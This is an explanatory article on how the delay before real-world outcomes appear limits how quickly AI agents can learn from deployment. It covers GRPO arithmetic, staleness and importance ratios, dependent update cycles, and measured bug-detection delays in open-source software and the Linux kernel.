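# How delayed outcomes of real work limit how fast AI agents learn from deployment

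## What it means for an agent to learn from the results of its work

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a code editor. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare reports. The result of each finished job can be used to change how the agent works next time. People in the field call this learning from deployment, as opposed to the training that developers do before release. It can start only once the result can be observed. Outcome latency is the time between the end of the work and that point, and it ranges from minutes to years.

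Suppose a company that sells software subscriptions has a coding agent change its billing system so that customers who switch plans mid-month pay a prorated share of each plan's price. The agent finishes in forty minutes, and the automated tests pass six minutes later. A human reviewer reads the change that afternoon, comments on one confusing line and approves the rest. Five weeks later, a customer complains that an invoice charged for three days twice. After a year, the first annual contracts written under the new code renew at the wrong price because of a hidden bug.

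This one piece of work produced four conflicting results. On the evening of the first day, all the evidence suggested that the change was good. An agent that learned only from that evidence would become more likely to write the same kind of code again, with the same fault. A test that simulated a renewal date could have caught the problem in minutes, but nobody wrote one because nobody had thought of it.

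### The agent and its policy

NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for the company's training software, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, passes the model's requests to the tools and determines when to stop. Running the agent on a task produces a rollout, the ordered record of one complete attempt. For the billing change, the rollout contains every file the agent opened, every edit, and every command with its output. A reward is a number, typically between 0 and 1, that scores the attempt. During training, a program called a verifier computes the reward, for instance by running tests. After deployment, the reward has to be based on real events, such as an approval, a complaint or a refund.

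The policy is the agent's current way of choosing actions. In any situation, it gives each possible next action a probability. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and c is the context (everything the model reads before it acts, including instructions and stored notes). This definition fits a deployed agent better than NVIDIA's, which covers the model alone. Two agents with identical weights but different notes can handle the same billing request differently, so they have different policies.

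### How reward changes the policy

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), names trial-and-error search and delayed reward as its two most important distinguishing features. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the idea behind policy gradients, one large family of methods, as raising the probabilities of actions that lead to higher return and lowering those of actions that lead to lower return. Return is the total reward over an attempt.

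The method that Mirtaheri and colleagues used for weight training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows the arithmetic. The agent makes sixteen separate attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a reward. The training program then computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group

Say four of sixteen attempts at the billing change pass all the tests and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25. The program adjusts the weights to make the actions in the passing attempts somewhat more probable and those in the failing attempts somewhat less probable. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the rewards.

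Such an update raises or lowers the probabilities of good and useless actions together. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, shows why with a formula. The probability of a rollout is the probability of its starting situation multiplied by two factors for each step: the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment responds as it did. Training cannot change the environment's factors, so it can make a successful rollout more probable only by raising the probabilities of the actions in it, including both the crucial check of a price table and the pointless reopening of a file. Pointless actions turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so the increases and decreases in their probabilities roughly cancel, but only over many attempts.

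Deployment rarely gives an agent repeated attempts at the same task. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a training gym, where an agent can retry a task and get feedback each time, with ordinary use, where the agent delivers one result and the user responds once and moves on. Outcomes that arrive late also tend to come from a single attempt, because no company will run sixteen versions of its billing system side by side for a year to see which ones renew contracts correctly.

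### Changing the weights or changing the notes

A developer who wants the billing agent to stop making the renewal mistake can train the weights, as above, or leave them alone and change what the model reads. For example, the developer could add "When a change affects plan prices, test an annual renewal" to the agent's instructions or to a store of notes that the agent searches before it starts.

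Notes are much quicker to change than weights. An agent can write a note as soon as it receives the verdict on a task and use it on the next task. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that weight updates need training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks each time, and that they risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it acquires new ones. But notes compete for limited room in the context, and they can appear in prompts where they don't apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a repair rule that an agent learned from one kind of bug and that a shared memory later inserts into prompts about quite different bugs.

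Agents can learn both from records kept in context and from weight training, at least when results come promptly. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, a stream of related tasks in each of four settings, 109 tasks in all: bugs in one code repository, file-handling jobs, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. Without any learning, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping records of earlier attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight training to the same records raised it to 51.6%. The gain from training looks small, but logs of the agents' actions suggest that it helped restore useful habits. Agents that relied on old records alone looked up less information and often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, and weight training partly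 reversed this.

Tablan and colleagues kept the weights frozen throughout. Their agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and after each conversation it learned a single bit: correct or incorrect. From that bit and the transcript it wrote a short rule for later use. Its success rate over the four rounds was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When a failed attempt also brought the correct sequence of actions, the figure was 2.6 times. (All three authors work for the company that makes the memory system in the experiment.)

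The better route seems to depend on the work. Tan and colleagues tried several methods with another small model. On AI research tasks, training the weights on single live attempts raised the score by 5.6 points over the unchanged agent, and retrieving successful past cases raised it by 2.5. On office tasks, retrieval raised the score by 0.9 points and weight training lowered it by 0.4. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) similarly reports that methods that change only the prompt fit new material quickly but get worse on later tasks, while reinforcement learning adapts best to changed knowledge but does worse when the reward is noisy.

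In the experiments of Mirtaheri, Tablan and Tan, feedback arrived as soon as the attempt ended. Tablan and colleagues name three real counterparts of their one-bit verdict: a customer confirming that the problem is solved, a later check passing, and a human reviewer signing off. A program gives the verdict immediately in the benchmark, but in a real bank the check might run that night and the customer might take a month to reply. These experiments therefore show that agents can learn from outcomes they already have, but leave open what happens while agents wait for outcomes. Writing a note instead of retraining lets an agent act sooner on a result it has seen, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the result itself, such as a renewal.

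### Task length, outcome latency and credit assignment

Discussions of "long" tasks and "delayed" rewards often run together three separate quantities.

Task length is how long the work itself takes. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. The figure measures difficulty, not the time the agent spends, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't measure waiting for results, since METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a program can evaluate. A model could therefore reach a time horizon of a month without anyone knowing whether it can learn from an outcome that takes a month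 to appear.

Outcome latency begins when the task ends, so it doesn't include task length. An agent might spend days moving a large program to another programming language and get its score within an hour of finishing, because the old tests still apply. It might also change one rounding rule in two minutes and need a year to find out what the change did. The billing change took forty minutes, but the latency of its four results ranges from six minutes to a year.

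Credit assignment is the problem of working out which action caused a result. It can be hard when the result is immediate and easy when the result is very late, as the billing system shows:

| Result of the billing change | Outcome latency | Finding the responsible action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tests pass | 6 minutes | Hard: one score covers the whole attempt |
| Reviewer's comment | Same afternoon | Easy: the comment is attached to a line of code |
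| Customer's complaint | 5 weeks | Hard: other people have changed the billing code since |
| Wrong renewal price | 1 year | Easy: the version history leads to a single line |

The research literature usually measures delay in steps rather than clock time, which can cause confusion here. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the depth of a problem as the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome, and gives two reasons why an outcome may be far off. Success may need a long chain of further actions, as when an agent must pick up a key now to open a door much later. Or the decisive action may already be over and its effect observed late, so the learner has to ignore everything irrelevant that happened in between. The renewal fault is of this second kind, but its delay in steps may be zero,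 because the agent's attempt ended after forty minutes and the following year added no actions to that rollout. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls rewards delayed when they come at the end of an attempt, which may be only minutes later.

Experiments on delay in this sense therefore provide little evidence about the effects of calendar time. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) describes tests on simulated control tasks with rewards up to 100 steps late. Delaying rewards hurt two learning algorithms less than delaying observations or actions. Performance still fell quickly as the reward delay grew on humanoid walking, where it is less obvious which movement earned the reward. This finding is about credit assignment rather than waiting time, because a simulator gets through 100 steps in very little time and the algorithms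 could start the next attempt straight away.

In practice, a long delay also makes it harder to identify the cause of an outcome. In the five weeks before the complaint, colleagues edited the billing code, prices changed and other agents worked on neighbouring systems, and any of these could have caused the double charge. Common training methods are bad at separating such causes. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that policy-gradient algorithms raise the probabilities of the actions that came before a reward, whatever effect those actions had on it. Logging which version of the agent made which change can help a company trace the complaint back, but it doesn't shorten the five-week wait. The delay at issue here is outcome latency, the wait that remains even when everyone knows exactly which line was at fault.

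### How often an agent can act, learn and act again

An update cycle is one round of doing work, observing the outcomes, training on them and releasing the changed agent. If test results are enough, the billing agent can go through many rounds in a day, which is how developers train agents on automatically checked tasks. Even with instant training and release, it can complete at most ten rounds a year if it must wait five weeks for complaints before each change, and only one if it must wait for renewals.

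Running more agents does not raise that number. A company could set a thousand copies to work on a thousand billing systems and have a thousand renewal outcomes a year later. Those outcomes would expose faults that a single system never shows, but they would all be evidence about the policy the copies started with. If the corrected agent introduces a new fault into the renewal code, that fault takes another year to appear.

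*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers find it harder to use on work such as deciding what to research next, where success is "ill-defined or slow to confirm". These are two different obstacles. Whether a renewal price was wrong, for example, is well defined but takes time to confirm.

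If a result takes months, an agent may be able to act, learn from the result and act again only a few times a year. People disagree more about how much that number matters than about the number itself. One large batch of late outcomes might teach an agent nearly everything such outcomes can teach, in which case a year's latency delays learning by about a year, once. But if each corrected agent makes new mistakes that take another year to discover, the latency sets the pace of all later learning.

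## How delay limits the number of update cycles in a year

An update cycle has five stages. The agent does the work, the company waits for the outcomes, it collects enough of them for a batch, a training program changes the agent, and developers test the new version and release it. If each stage starts only when the one before it ends, the length of the cycle is their sum:

cycle time = work + wait + collection + training + testing and release

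A year has 8,760 hours, so

cycles per year = 8,760 ÷ cycle time in hours

All the cycles counted this way are dependent cycles, because the agent learns from the outcomes of each round of work before it starts the next.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, gets its coding agent through all five stages in about five hours by treating users' quick reactions as the outcome. A five-hour cycle can run 1,752 times a year, a 60-day cycle about six times, and a 180-day cycle about twice.

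### Which stage sets the pace

Suppose a billing agent's work takes an hour and the outcome arrives 60 days later. If collecting a batch takes a day, training takes a day, and testing and release take two, the cycle lasts just over 64 days, which allows 5.7 cycles a year. Hardware that trains ten times as fast would save 0.9 days per cycle and raise the count to 5.8. In a five-hour cycle with two hours of training, the same hardware would cut the cycle to 3.2 hours and raise the count from 1,752 a year to more than 2,700.

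Delay also limits updates inside data centres, on a scale of minutes. Training systems often divide their processors into two groups. One runs the agent on tasks to produce rollouts, and the other uses the rollouts to update the weights. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, found that the second group spent between 30% and 74% of its time waiting for rollouts when models trained on software-engineering tasks. In the run with the longest waits, it could process rollouts five times as fast as they arrived, so faster training hardware would only have increased the idle time.

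Collection can also be the longest stage. Suppose a company wants 50,000 outcomes per training round and 1,000 arrive each day. The batch takes 50 days to fill, so the company gets about seven cycles a year even if each outcome appears within an hour of the work. It could train on smaller batches, but single outcomes are noisy, because customers cancel for reasons unrelated to the agent and good code sometimes gets a bad review. Jackson and colleagues needed large batches to see progress even with fresh data.

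Running more agents fills a batch faster but doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. If the company completes 1,000 tasks a day and each outcome takes 60 days, the last task in a batch of 50,000 finishes on day 50 and its outcome arrives on day 110, which allows 3.3 cycles a year. At 10,000 tasks a day, the batch fills in five days and the last outcome arrives on day 65, which allows 5.6 cycles. Adding more agents can't raise the number above 6.1, because every cycle still includes the 60-day wait.

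Many outcomes also add little to a batch. In one of the runs by Chen and colleagues, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, so the advantages for those problems were all zero. Similarly, if only 1% of a deployed agent's renewals fail, a batch of 50,000 outcomes contains about 500 failures.

### Overlapping cycles

Delay doesn't cap the number of updates a company can make in a year, because its agents can keep working while it waits for outcomes. Suppose the agents complete 10,000 tasks every day and each outcome arrives 60 days later. For simplicity, assume also that training and testing take no time. From day 60 onwards, 10,000 outcomes arrive daily, and the company can train on them and release a new version every day, which makes 365 updates a year.

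A 60-day delay in outcomes caps the number of dependent cycles, in which each correction builds on the results of the last. Suppose the version deployed on day 0 mishandles renewals. The failures show up on day 60, and the company trains the mistake away that evening. The corrected agent now charges some departing customers twice, which nobody sees until day 120. The company corrects that mistake the same evening, and evidence about the new correction arrives on day 180. The company releases dozens of other versions between corrections, but it trains all of them on work done before the latest correction went out. Each dependent cycle still takes 60 days, so about six fit in a year.

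Daily updates are still useful because they use each outcome as soon as it arrives, and each day's 10,000 outcomes may expose faults that the previous day's did not. If an agent has many independent faults, all present from the start, daily updates could remove most of them in the weeks after day 60. But they cannot reveal the faults of a new version any sooner.

The number of tasks still waiting for an outcome follows from Little's law, a result in queueing theory:

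unresolved tasks = tasks per day × delay in days

At 10,000 tasks a day and a delay of 60 days, Little's law gives 600,000 unresolved tasks at any time. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) applies the same law to finished rollouts that queue up in a training system. If a new version has a hidden fault that affects every task, it will repeat the fault 600,000 times before the first delayed outcome reveals it. Doubling the number of tasks a day doubles this exposure to 1.2 million tasks, but the number of dependent cycles stays at six a year.

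### Staleness and the importance ratio

Overlapping cycles make the training data stale. When the outcomes of day 0 arrive, the agent that did the work is 60 versions old. Its rollouts are off-policy data for the current agent, and the simple policy-gradient update assumes on-policy data. Suppose the old agent skipped the renewal test in half its attempts, and the current agent almost never skips it. Half the old records contain the omission, so much of an uncorrected update addresses a habit the agent has already lost. The records also contain few examples of what the agent does now.

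The standard remedy is to weight each old record by how likely the current agent would be to produce it. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, give the usual definition for a single action a in a situation s:

importance ratio = π_new(a | s) ÷ π_old(a | s)

If the old agent took an action 20% of the time and the new agent takes it 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.5 and each record of that action counts half. For a whole rollout, the ratio is the new agent's probability of producing that rollout divided by the old agent's. Both probabilities contain the same factors for how the environment responded, so those cancel, leaving the product of the ratios at each step:

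importance ratio of a rollout = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

In principle this correction is exact on average, provided that the old agent had some chance of doing everything the new one does. But it multiplies the ratios from every step, so small differences between the agents can give a long piece of work a very large or very small weight. If the new agent is 1% more likely to take each action, every ratio is 1.01 and the product over 1,000 steps is about 21,000. If every ratio is 0.99, the product is about 1/23,000. For a language model, 1,000 steps is not many, because each step is a token, which is a word or part of one. Chen and colleagues set limits of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens per rollout.

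In real rollouts, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel, but a few rollouts can still get very large weights while most get almost none. An update that nominally uses 10,000 outcomes may then depend on a handful of them, and the next day's update may depend on a different handful.

Common training methods avoid the huge product by weighting each token separately and limiting how much its ratio can count. GRPO typically stops rewarding further movement once a token's ratio leaves the range 0.8 to 1.2. This limit, called clipping, keeps training steadier but leaves some data unused. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that with old data, clipping tends to exclude the tokens from which the model could learn most. These are tokens about which the model was uncertain, and their ratios tend to move furthest. In the paper's experiments without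 clipping, the model at first learned much better from old data, sometimes as well as from fresh data, but later collapsed.

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) traced a collapse of this kind to weighting each token separately, which ignores how unlikely the current agent is to reach that point in the attempt. For example, in an old, failed attempt, the agent might have opened the wrong database and then run forty sensible queries on it. The current agent would hardly ever open that database, so the ratio for that token is tiny. But it would still be likely to run the same queries once the database was open, so their ratios are close to 1. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of sensible queries in a situation the agent rarely reaches. Training still collapsed when Tian and colleagues blocked updates only for the tokens with tiny ratios, but it stayed stable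 when they blocked updates for the tokens that followed them in failed attempts.

Longer tasks make the problem worse even without extreme weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, use a lower bound on how much an update improves the agent:

improvement ≥ estimated gain − 4ξ × (expected sum, over all steps, of the difference between the old and new policies)

Here ξ is the size of the largest possible reward, and the difference at each step is half the total change in the probabilities of the possible actions. Because the penalty is a sum over steps, a rollout of 10,000 tokens has ten times the penalty of a rollout of 1,000 tokens with the same small difference per step. The estimated gain may still be larger than the penalty, but the guarantee weakens as rollouts get longer.

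### How much staleness training tolerates

Developers have closely measured the effects of staleness because it also arises in training that doesn't depend on customers or renewals. Some rollouts take far longer than others, and waiting for the slowest leaves expensive processors idle. Many systems therefore let the agent start new attempts while training continues, even though some of the data will be a few versions old. Chen and colleagues rejected data more than 16 updates old in two of their runs.

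Plain GRPO works poorly with data more than a few updates old. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with data of different ages. Training was stable with fresh data, but it collapsed near step 220 when the data were 8 updates old, near step 150 at 16 updates and near step 130 at 32, and it never recovered. Yang and colleagues tested a larger model, whose benchmark score stayed near 0.30 with a lag of one update. With a lag of eight, the score rose to about 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports a milder loss, in which average accuracy fell for all three algorithms in its experiments as the number of updates on each batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16.

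In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the number of updates between refreshes of the agent that produces the data. On two Llama models, training stayed stable when the product of the two was 1.6 millionths or less and collapsed when it was 3.2 millionths or more. Doubling the number of updates between refreshes therefore roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. An agent can safely move about the same total distance before it needs fresh data, whether it takes eight larger steps or thirty-two smaller ones. If that holds for deployed agents, frequent updates would do little to make up for slow outcomes, because 60 daily updates on old outcomes would move the agent little further than one large update every 60 days.

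They also found that instability can stay hidden. At the lowest learning rate that still led to collapse, the Llama models trained for 320 updates before the reward dropped. A company that made one such update a day would not see the drop for most of a year.

These results come from plain GRPO, and better corrections make much longer delays workable. Zheng and colleagues stored rollouts for a set number of updates and then trained on each one once, much as a company would train every day on work from 60 days earlier. With plain GRPO, learning got slower and ended at a lower level as the delay grew from 0 to 256 updates. Their method measures how far the ratios in a whole batch are from 1 on average, and drops only the most extreme tokens until that average is acceptable. It excluded 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% for ordinary clipping, and it matched training on fresh data at a delay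 of 256 updates in tests on six models of up to 32 billion weights.

The experiment by Tian and colleagues comes closest to separating updates from dependent cycles. They gave each model 4,096 updates. Under standard GRPO, the current model produced new rollouts 1,024 times. Under their method, it did so four times, with 1,024 updates on each batch. Their method loosens the clipping limits and discards a failed attempt once any of its tokens has become very improbable. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models. On the fifth, Qwen3-8B, its average accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 50.3% for standard GRPO. Standard GRPO with only four rounds of rollouts did much worse, reaching 41.2% on that model.

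For one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they also varied the number of refreshes:

| Method | Times the model produced new data | Updates on each batch | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GRPO | 1,024 | 4 | 47.3% |
| Tian and colleagues | 8 | 512 | 47.3% |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 | 1,024 | 48.0% |
| Tian and colleagues | 2 | 2,048 | 46.1% |
| Tian and colleagues | 1 | 4,096 | 45.7% |

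Differences of about a point mean little here, because each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the benchmarks. Still, four rounds of data worked about as well as a thousand, and a single round scored only about two points lower. This is encouraging for a company that gets six dependent cycles a year. But every round contained more than 32,000 groups of attempts with instant, reliable scores, and the problems were similar to those in the model's earlier training. The result may not hold for work where fixing one fault exposes another.

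Work with tools may be more sensitive to stale data. Li and colleagues trained a small model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over several turns. It reached 45.06% with synchronized training but only 29.24% with unfiltered stale data. The gap was much smaller for a larger model that answered problems in a single turn, which reached 41.07% and 36.34% respectively. Discarding the stalest rollouts closed both gaps and raised the tool-using model to 47.91%. This worked because the training system produced more rollouts than it needed, and much of their age came from waiting in a queue. A company whose outcomes take 60 days to arrive could not do the same, because discarding everything older than a few days would leave it with nothing to train on.

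*Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (Hoy, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't use importance ratios. The method makes small random changes to the weights, scores each changed copy on a set of tasks, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. On a simulated shopping site, the agent completed 72.7% of tasks when all scores were fresh and 66.4% when half of each batch was stale, with some scores 128 updates old. Staler training also damaged other skills more. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the original model scored 80.2%, the freshly trained one 76.0% and the one trained on the stalest mix 66.7%. The experiment covered one model with one run per condition, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

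All these experiments count staleness in updates, while a business counts it in days. The conversion is straightforward:

staleness in updates = unresolved tasks ÷ tasks per update

With 600,000 unresolved tasks and the batches of 512 that Chen and colleagues used, the data would be about 1,170 updates old. That is far beyond their limit of 16 and slightly beyond what Tian and colleagues tested successfully with four refreshes. With one update a day on 10,000 outcomes, the data would be 60 updates old, well within the range that Zheng and colleagues handled. So a 60-day delay looks manageable for current training methods if the company uses large batches and a good correction. However, these methods deal only with changes in the agent, and mathematics problems don't change while a model trains on them.

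### What changes during the wait

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes four ways a deployed agent's situation changes, and the billing agent would face all four. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, since every edit alters the code it will work on next. Outside events also change them, as when a payment provider changes its interface. The company's goals change, perhaps from fast delivery to fewer refunds. New cases also arise that nobody anticipated during training, such as the first customer to pay in a currency without decimal places.

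The importance ratio cannot correct for such changes, because the environment's factors cancel only if the environment would respond to the new agent as it did to the old one. If customers have become more sensitive to price during the wait, those factors have changed and their new values are unknown. Even with perfect weights, 60-day-old outcomes would show how the current agent would have done 60 days ago.

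The base model may change too. Behdin and colleagues write that most providers of large language models release new ones every few months. During a six-month wait, two new models come out if a provider releases one every three months, and three if it releases one every two months. By the time a company that adopts every release receives its six-month outcomes, it will have replaced the agent's base model two or three times. This changes the agent much more than a series of small updates does. The new model may not make the old mistakes, or it may make different ones. It may also divide text into different tokens, so that the token-by-token ratios can't be calculated. Adjustments that the company trained into the old weights don't transfer automatically, though written notes can go into the new model's context the same day.

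Behdin and colleagues conclude that agents should never stop learning after release, because the world is too large and changeable for any policy an agent can represent to remain the best one. They argue that an agent with fixed weights wastes any trustworthy reward available to it. They criticize the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", because performance declines until people notice and retrain the agent, then declines again. They prefer an agent that decides for itself when and how to update.

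This is a good argument for using outcomes as they arrive, but doing so helps agents less when their outcomes arrive late. The two commercial examples both have fast feedback: Cursor's code-completion tool, and Lyft's system for assigning drivers to rides, which learns from the results of its matches in real time and brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. With a 60-day delay, an agent that learns continually is still 60 days behind. If customers' behaviour changes on 1 March, the first outcomes that reflect the change come in at the end of April. If it changes again every month, the agent is always learning about conditions that no longer hold.

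Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that rewards may come late. They suggest that when the delay is too long for useful credit assignment, an agent may still be able to learn from differences in the estimated value of the situations it passes through. They limit their position to cases where a reliable signal exists, and don't say how soon the signal must come.

### Time that developers add on purpose

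A company would shorten four of the five stages if it could, but it may have good reasons to lengthen testing and release. An update can fix one fault and damage something else, as the loss of general skills in the shopping experiment shows. Jackson and colleagues test every new version of Cursor's agent before releasing it, and those tests fit into the five hours. A bank or hospital might want weeks of trials, with people reviewing the agent's work and a small group of users trying it first.

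Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy becomes unsafe as the world changes, in response to the view that it is safer because developers can test it thoroughly and catalogue its failures before release. They say companies should monitor a learning agent constantly and keep an older version ready to take over. Their example of Lyft suggests that such safeguards take time. Lyft's developers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and the company ran extensive experiments that alternated between the old and new policies in live service before it released the system worldwide.

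Tests can overlap, as waiting periods can, so a company can have fourteen daily versions in two-week trials at once and still release one each day. But each outcome then takes two weeks longer to affect the agent's work, so the dependent cycle still grows by two weeks. For an agent with a five-hour cycle, this would cut the number of rounds a year from 1,752 to about 26. A 60-day cycle would lengthen to 74 days, which would cut the number from about six to about five. Thorough testing therefore slows learning relatively little for agents whose outcomes are slow. It is also more useful for them, since any fault that gets past the tests will go unnoticed for another 60 days.

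## How long the results of real work take to appear

Contracts fix the dates of some results in advance. A customer on an annual plan decides after a year whether to renew, however quickly an agent wrote the plan's billing code. A software fault, by contrast, may be found within hours or only after twenty years. This delay is unusually easy to measure, because version-control systems record when each line of code was added or changed, so researchers can trace a repaired fault back to the change that introduced it.

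Some studies of faults measure time to detection, which ends when somebody reports the fault, while others measure lifespan, which ends when somebody fixes it. A learning agent can train on a confirmed report before anyone has written the fix, so its outcome latency ends at detection, and lifespans overstate that latency somewhat.

### Faults that automated testing finds

A fuzzer repeatedly runs other software on randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes, memory errors and hangs. It keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them further. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for several hundred open-source projects.

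*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported in 316 projects. The median time from the introduction of a bug to its detection was 5 days. With that delay, an agent that needed each result before starting its next attempt could complete at most 73 cycles a year. Bugs that occurred so often that they blocked further testing took a median of 0.6 days to detect, while flaky bugs, which the same input triggers only some of the time, took a median of 34 days.

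Another study of the same service found much longer delays. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) searched the projects' histories for the change that introduced each piece of faulty code. The 8,048 bugs they could trace had a median lifespan of 324 days. Developers took a median of only 2 days to fix a bug after the fuzzer reported it, so nearly all of that time passed before the bug was detected.

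The two results differ mainly because of when the search began. Ding and Le Goues relied on OSS-Fuzz's record of when each bug appeared, while Keller and colleagues found that 47% of the bugs they traced were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. A fuzzer also tests only the parts of a program that developers have connected to it. The wait is roughly five days when a suitable test is already running. The 324-day figure includes the time before anyone set one up.

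There are many faults a fuzzer can't find. Only 9.2% of the bugs that Keller and colleagues compared were of the same type as a publicly listed security flaw in the same project. Charging the wrong price doesn't crash the program, so a fuzzer would also miss the billing agent's renewal fault unless a developer had added a check that stops the program whenever the price differs from the contract.

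### Faults that wait for someone to notice

Keller and colleagues compared their 324 days with an earlier study's estimate that security flaws in open-source software had a median lifespan of 438 days. That study took the median within each project and then the median across projects. Some types of flaw lasted much longer. Ding and Le Goues note that the earlier study's median for buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for the data, was 781 days.

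GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2020) reports that a vulnerability in an open-source package typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years, and that a fix then takes 4.4 weeks. The 218-week figure is probably too high, according to a footnote. Security notices often list only "version X and earlier" as affected, so GitHub counted from the oldest version covered, although the flaw may have entered the code much later.

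The lifetimes of ordinary bugs vary just as widely. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) studied 16 Java and Python projects. Developers fixed many faults within a day to a week of introducing them, but others lasted months or years. Among faults that survived the first day, the most common lifetimes were 256 to 512 days in the Java projects and 128 to 256 days in the Python ones. These are underestimates, because the study dated each fault from the oldest version in which its test could still reproduce it.

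The largest collection comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 bugs whose fixes named the change that introduced them. The median lifetime was 0.7 years and the average was 2.1 years. Race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, had a median lifetime of 2.6 years and an average of 5.1 years.

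One of Qu's examples shows that the delay may have little to do with the difficulty of the test. In August 2006, a developer introduced a memory leak while fixing a fault in the kernel's network code. Another developer repaired the leak in August 2025 and noted that running an existing test script in a loop reproduced it in about 20 minutes. Apparently nobody had run the script that way in the 19 years since the leak was introduced.

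Faulty fixes are especially relevant to dependent cycles because each is a correction that itself needs correcting. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 cases in the Linux kernel in which a security fix missed part of the problem or caused a new one. Most took 50 to 200 days to come to light, and one took 1,564 days. If each round of correction took 50 to 200 days, about two to seven rounds would fit in a year. The sample is small and includes only faulty fixes that somebody eventually noticed.

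| Result | What the clock measures | Delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug frequent enough to block further fuzzing | Introduction to detection | Median 0.6 days | Ding and Le Goues |
| Bug under continuous fuzzing | Introduction to detection | Median 5 days | Ding and Le Goues |
| Flaky bug under continuous fuzzing | Introduction to detection | Median 34 days | Ding and Le Goues |
| Faulty security fix in Linux | First fix to second fix | Mostly 50–200 days | Liu and colleagues |
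| Linux kernel bug | Introduction to fix | Median 0.7 years, average 2.1 | Qu |
| Bug found by fuzzing, traced to its origin | Introduction to fix | Median 324 days | Keller and colleagues |
| Security flaw in open-source software | Introduction to fix | Median 438 days | Earlier study, quoted by Keller and colleagues |
| Race condition in the Linux kernel | Introduction to fix | Median 2.6 years, average 5.1 | Qu |
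| Security flaw in an open-source package | Oldest affected version to disclosure | Typically 218 weeks | GitHub |

Even when a fault is detected, whoever caused it may not find out. Keller and colleagues found that the developer who introduced a bug also fixed it in only 46% of cases, and they regard the rest as missed chances to learn. A company that uses agents can avoid missing these chances by adding every confirmed fault to the agents' training data.

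### How AI bug-finding has changed the delays

The older figures describe code that people mostly wrote, and in which people and fuzzers did the searching. In 2026 AI systems took over much more of the search. In April Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and it gave selected partners access. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by notable organizations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. By 13 November the year's total for all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*

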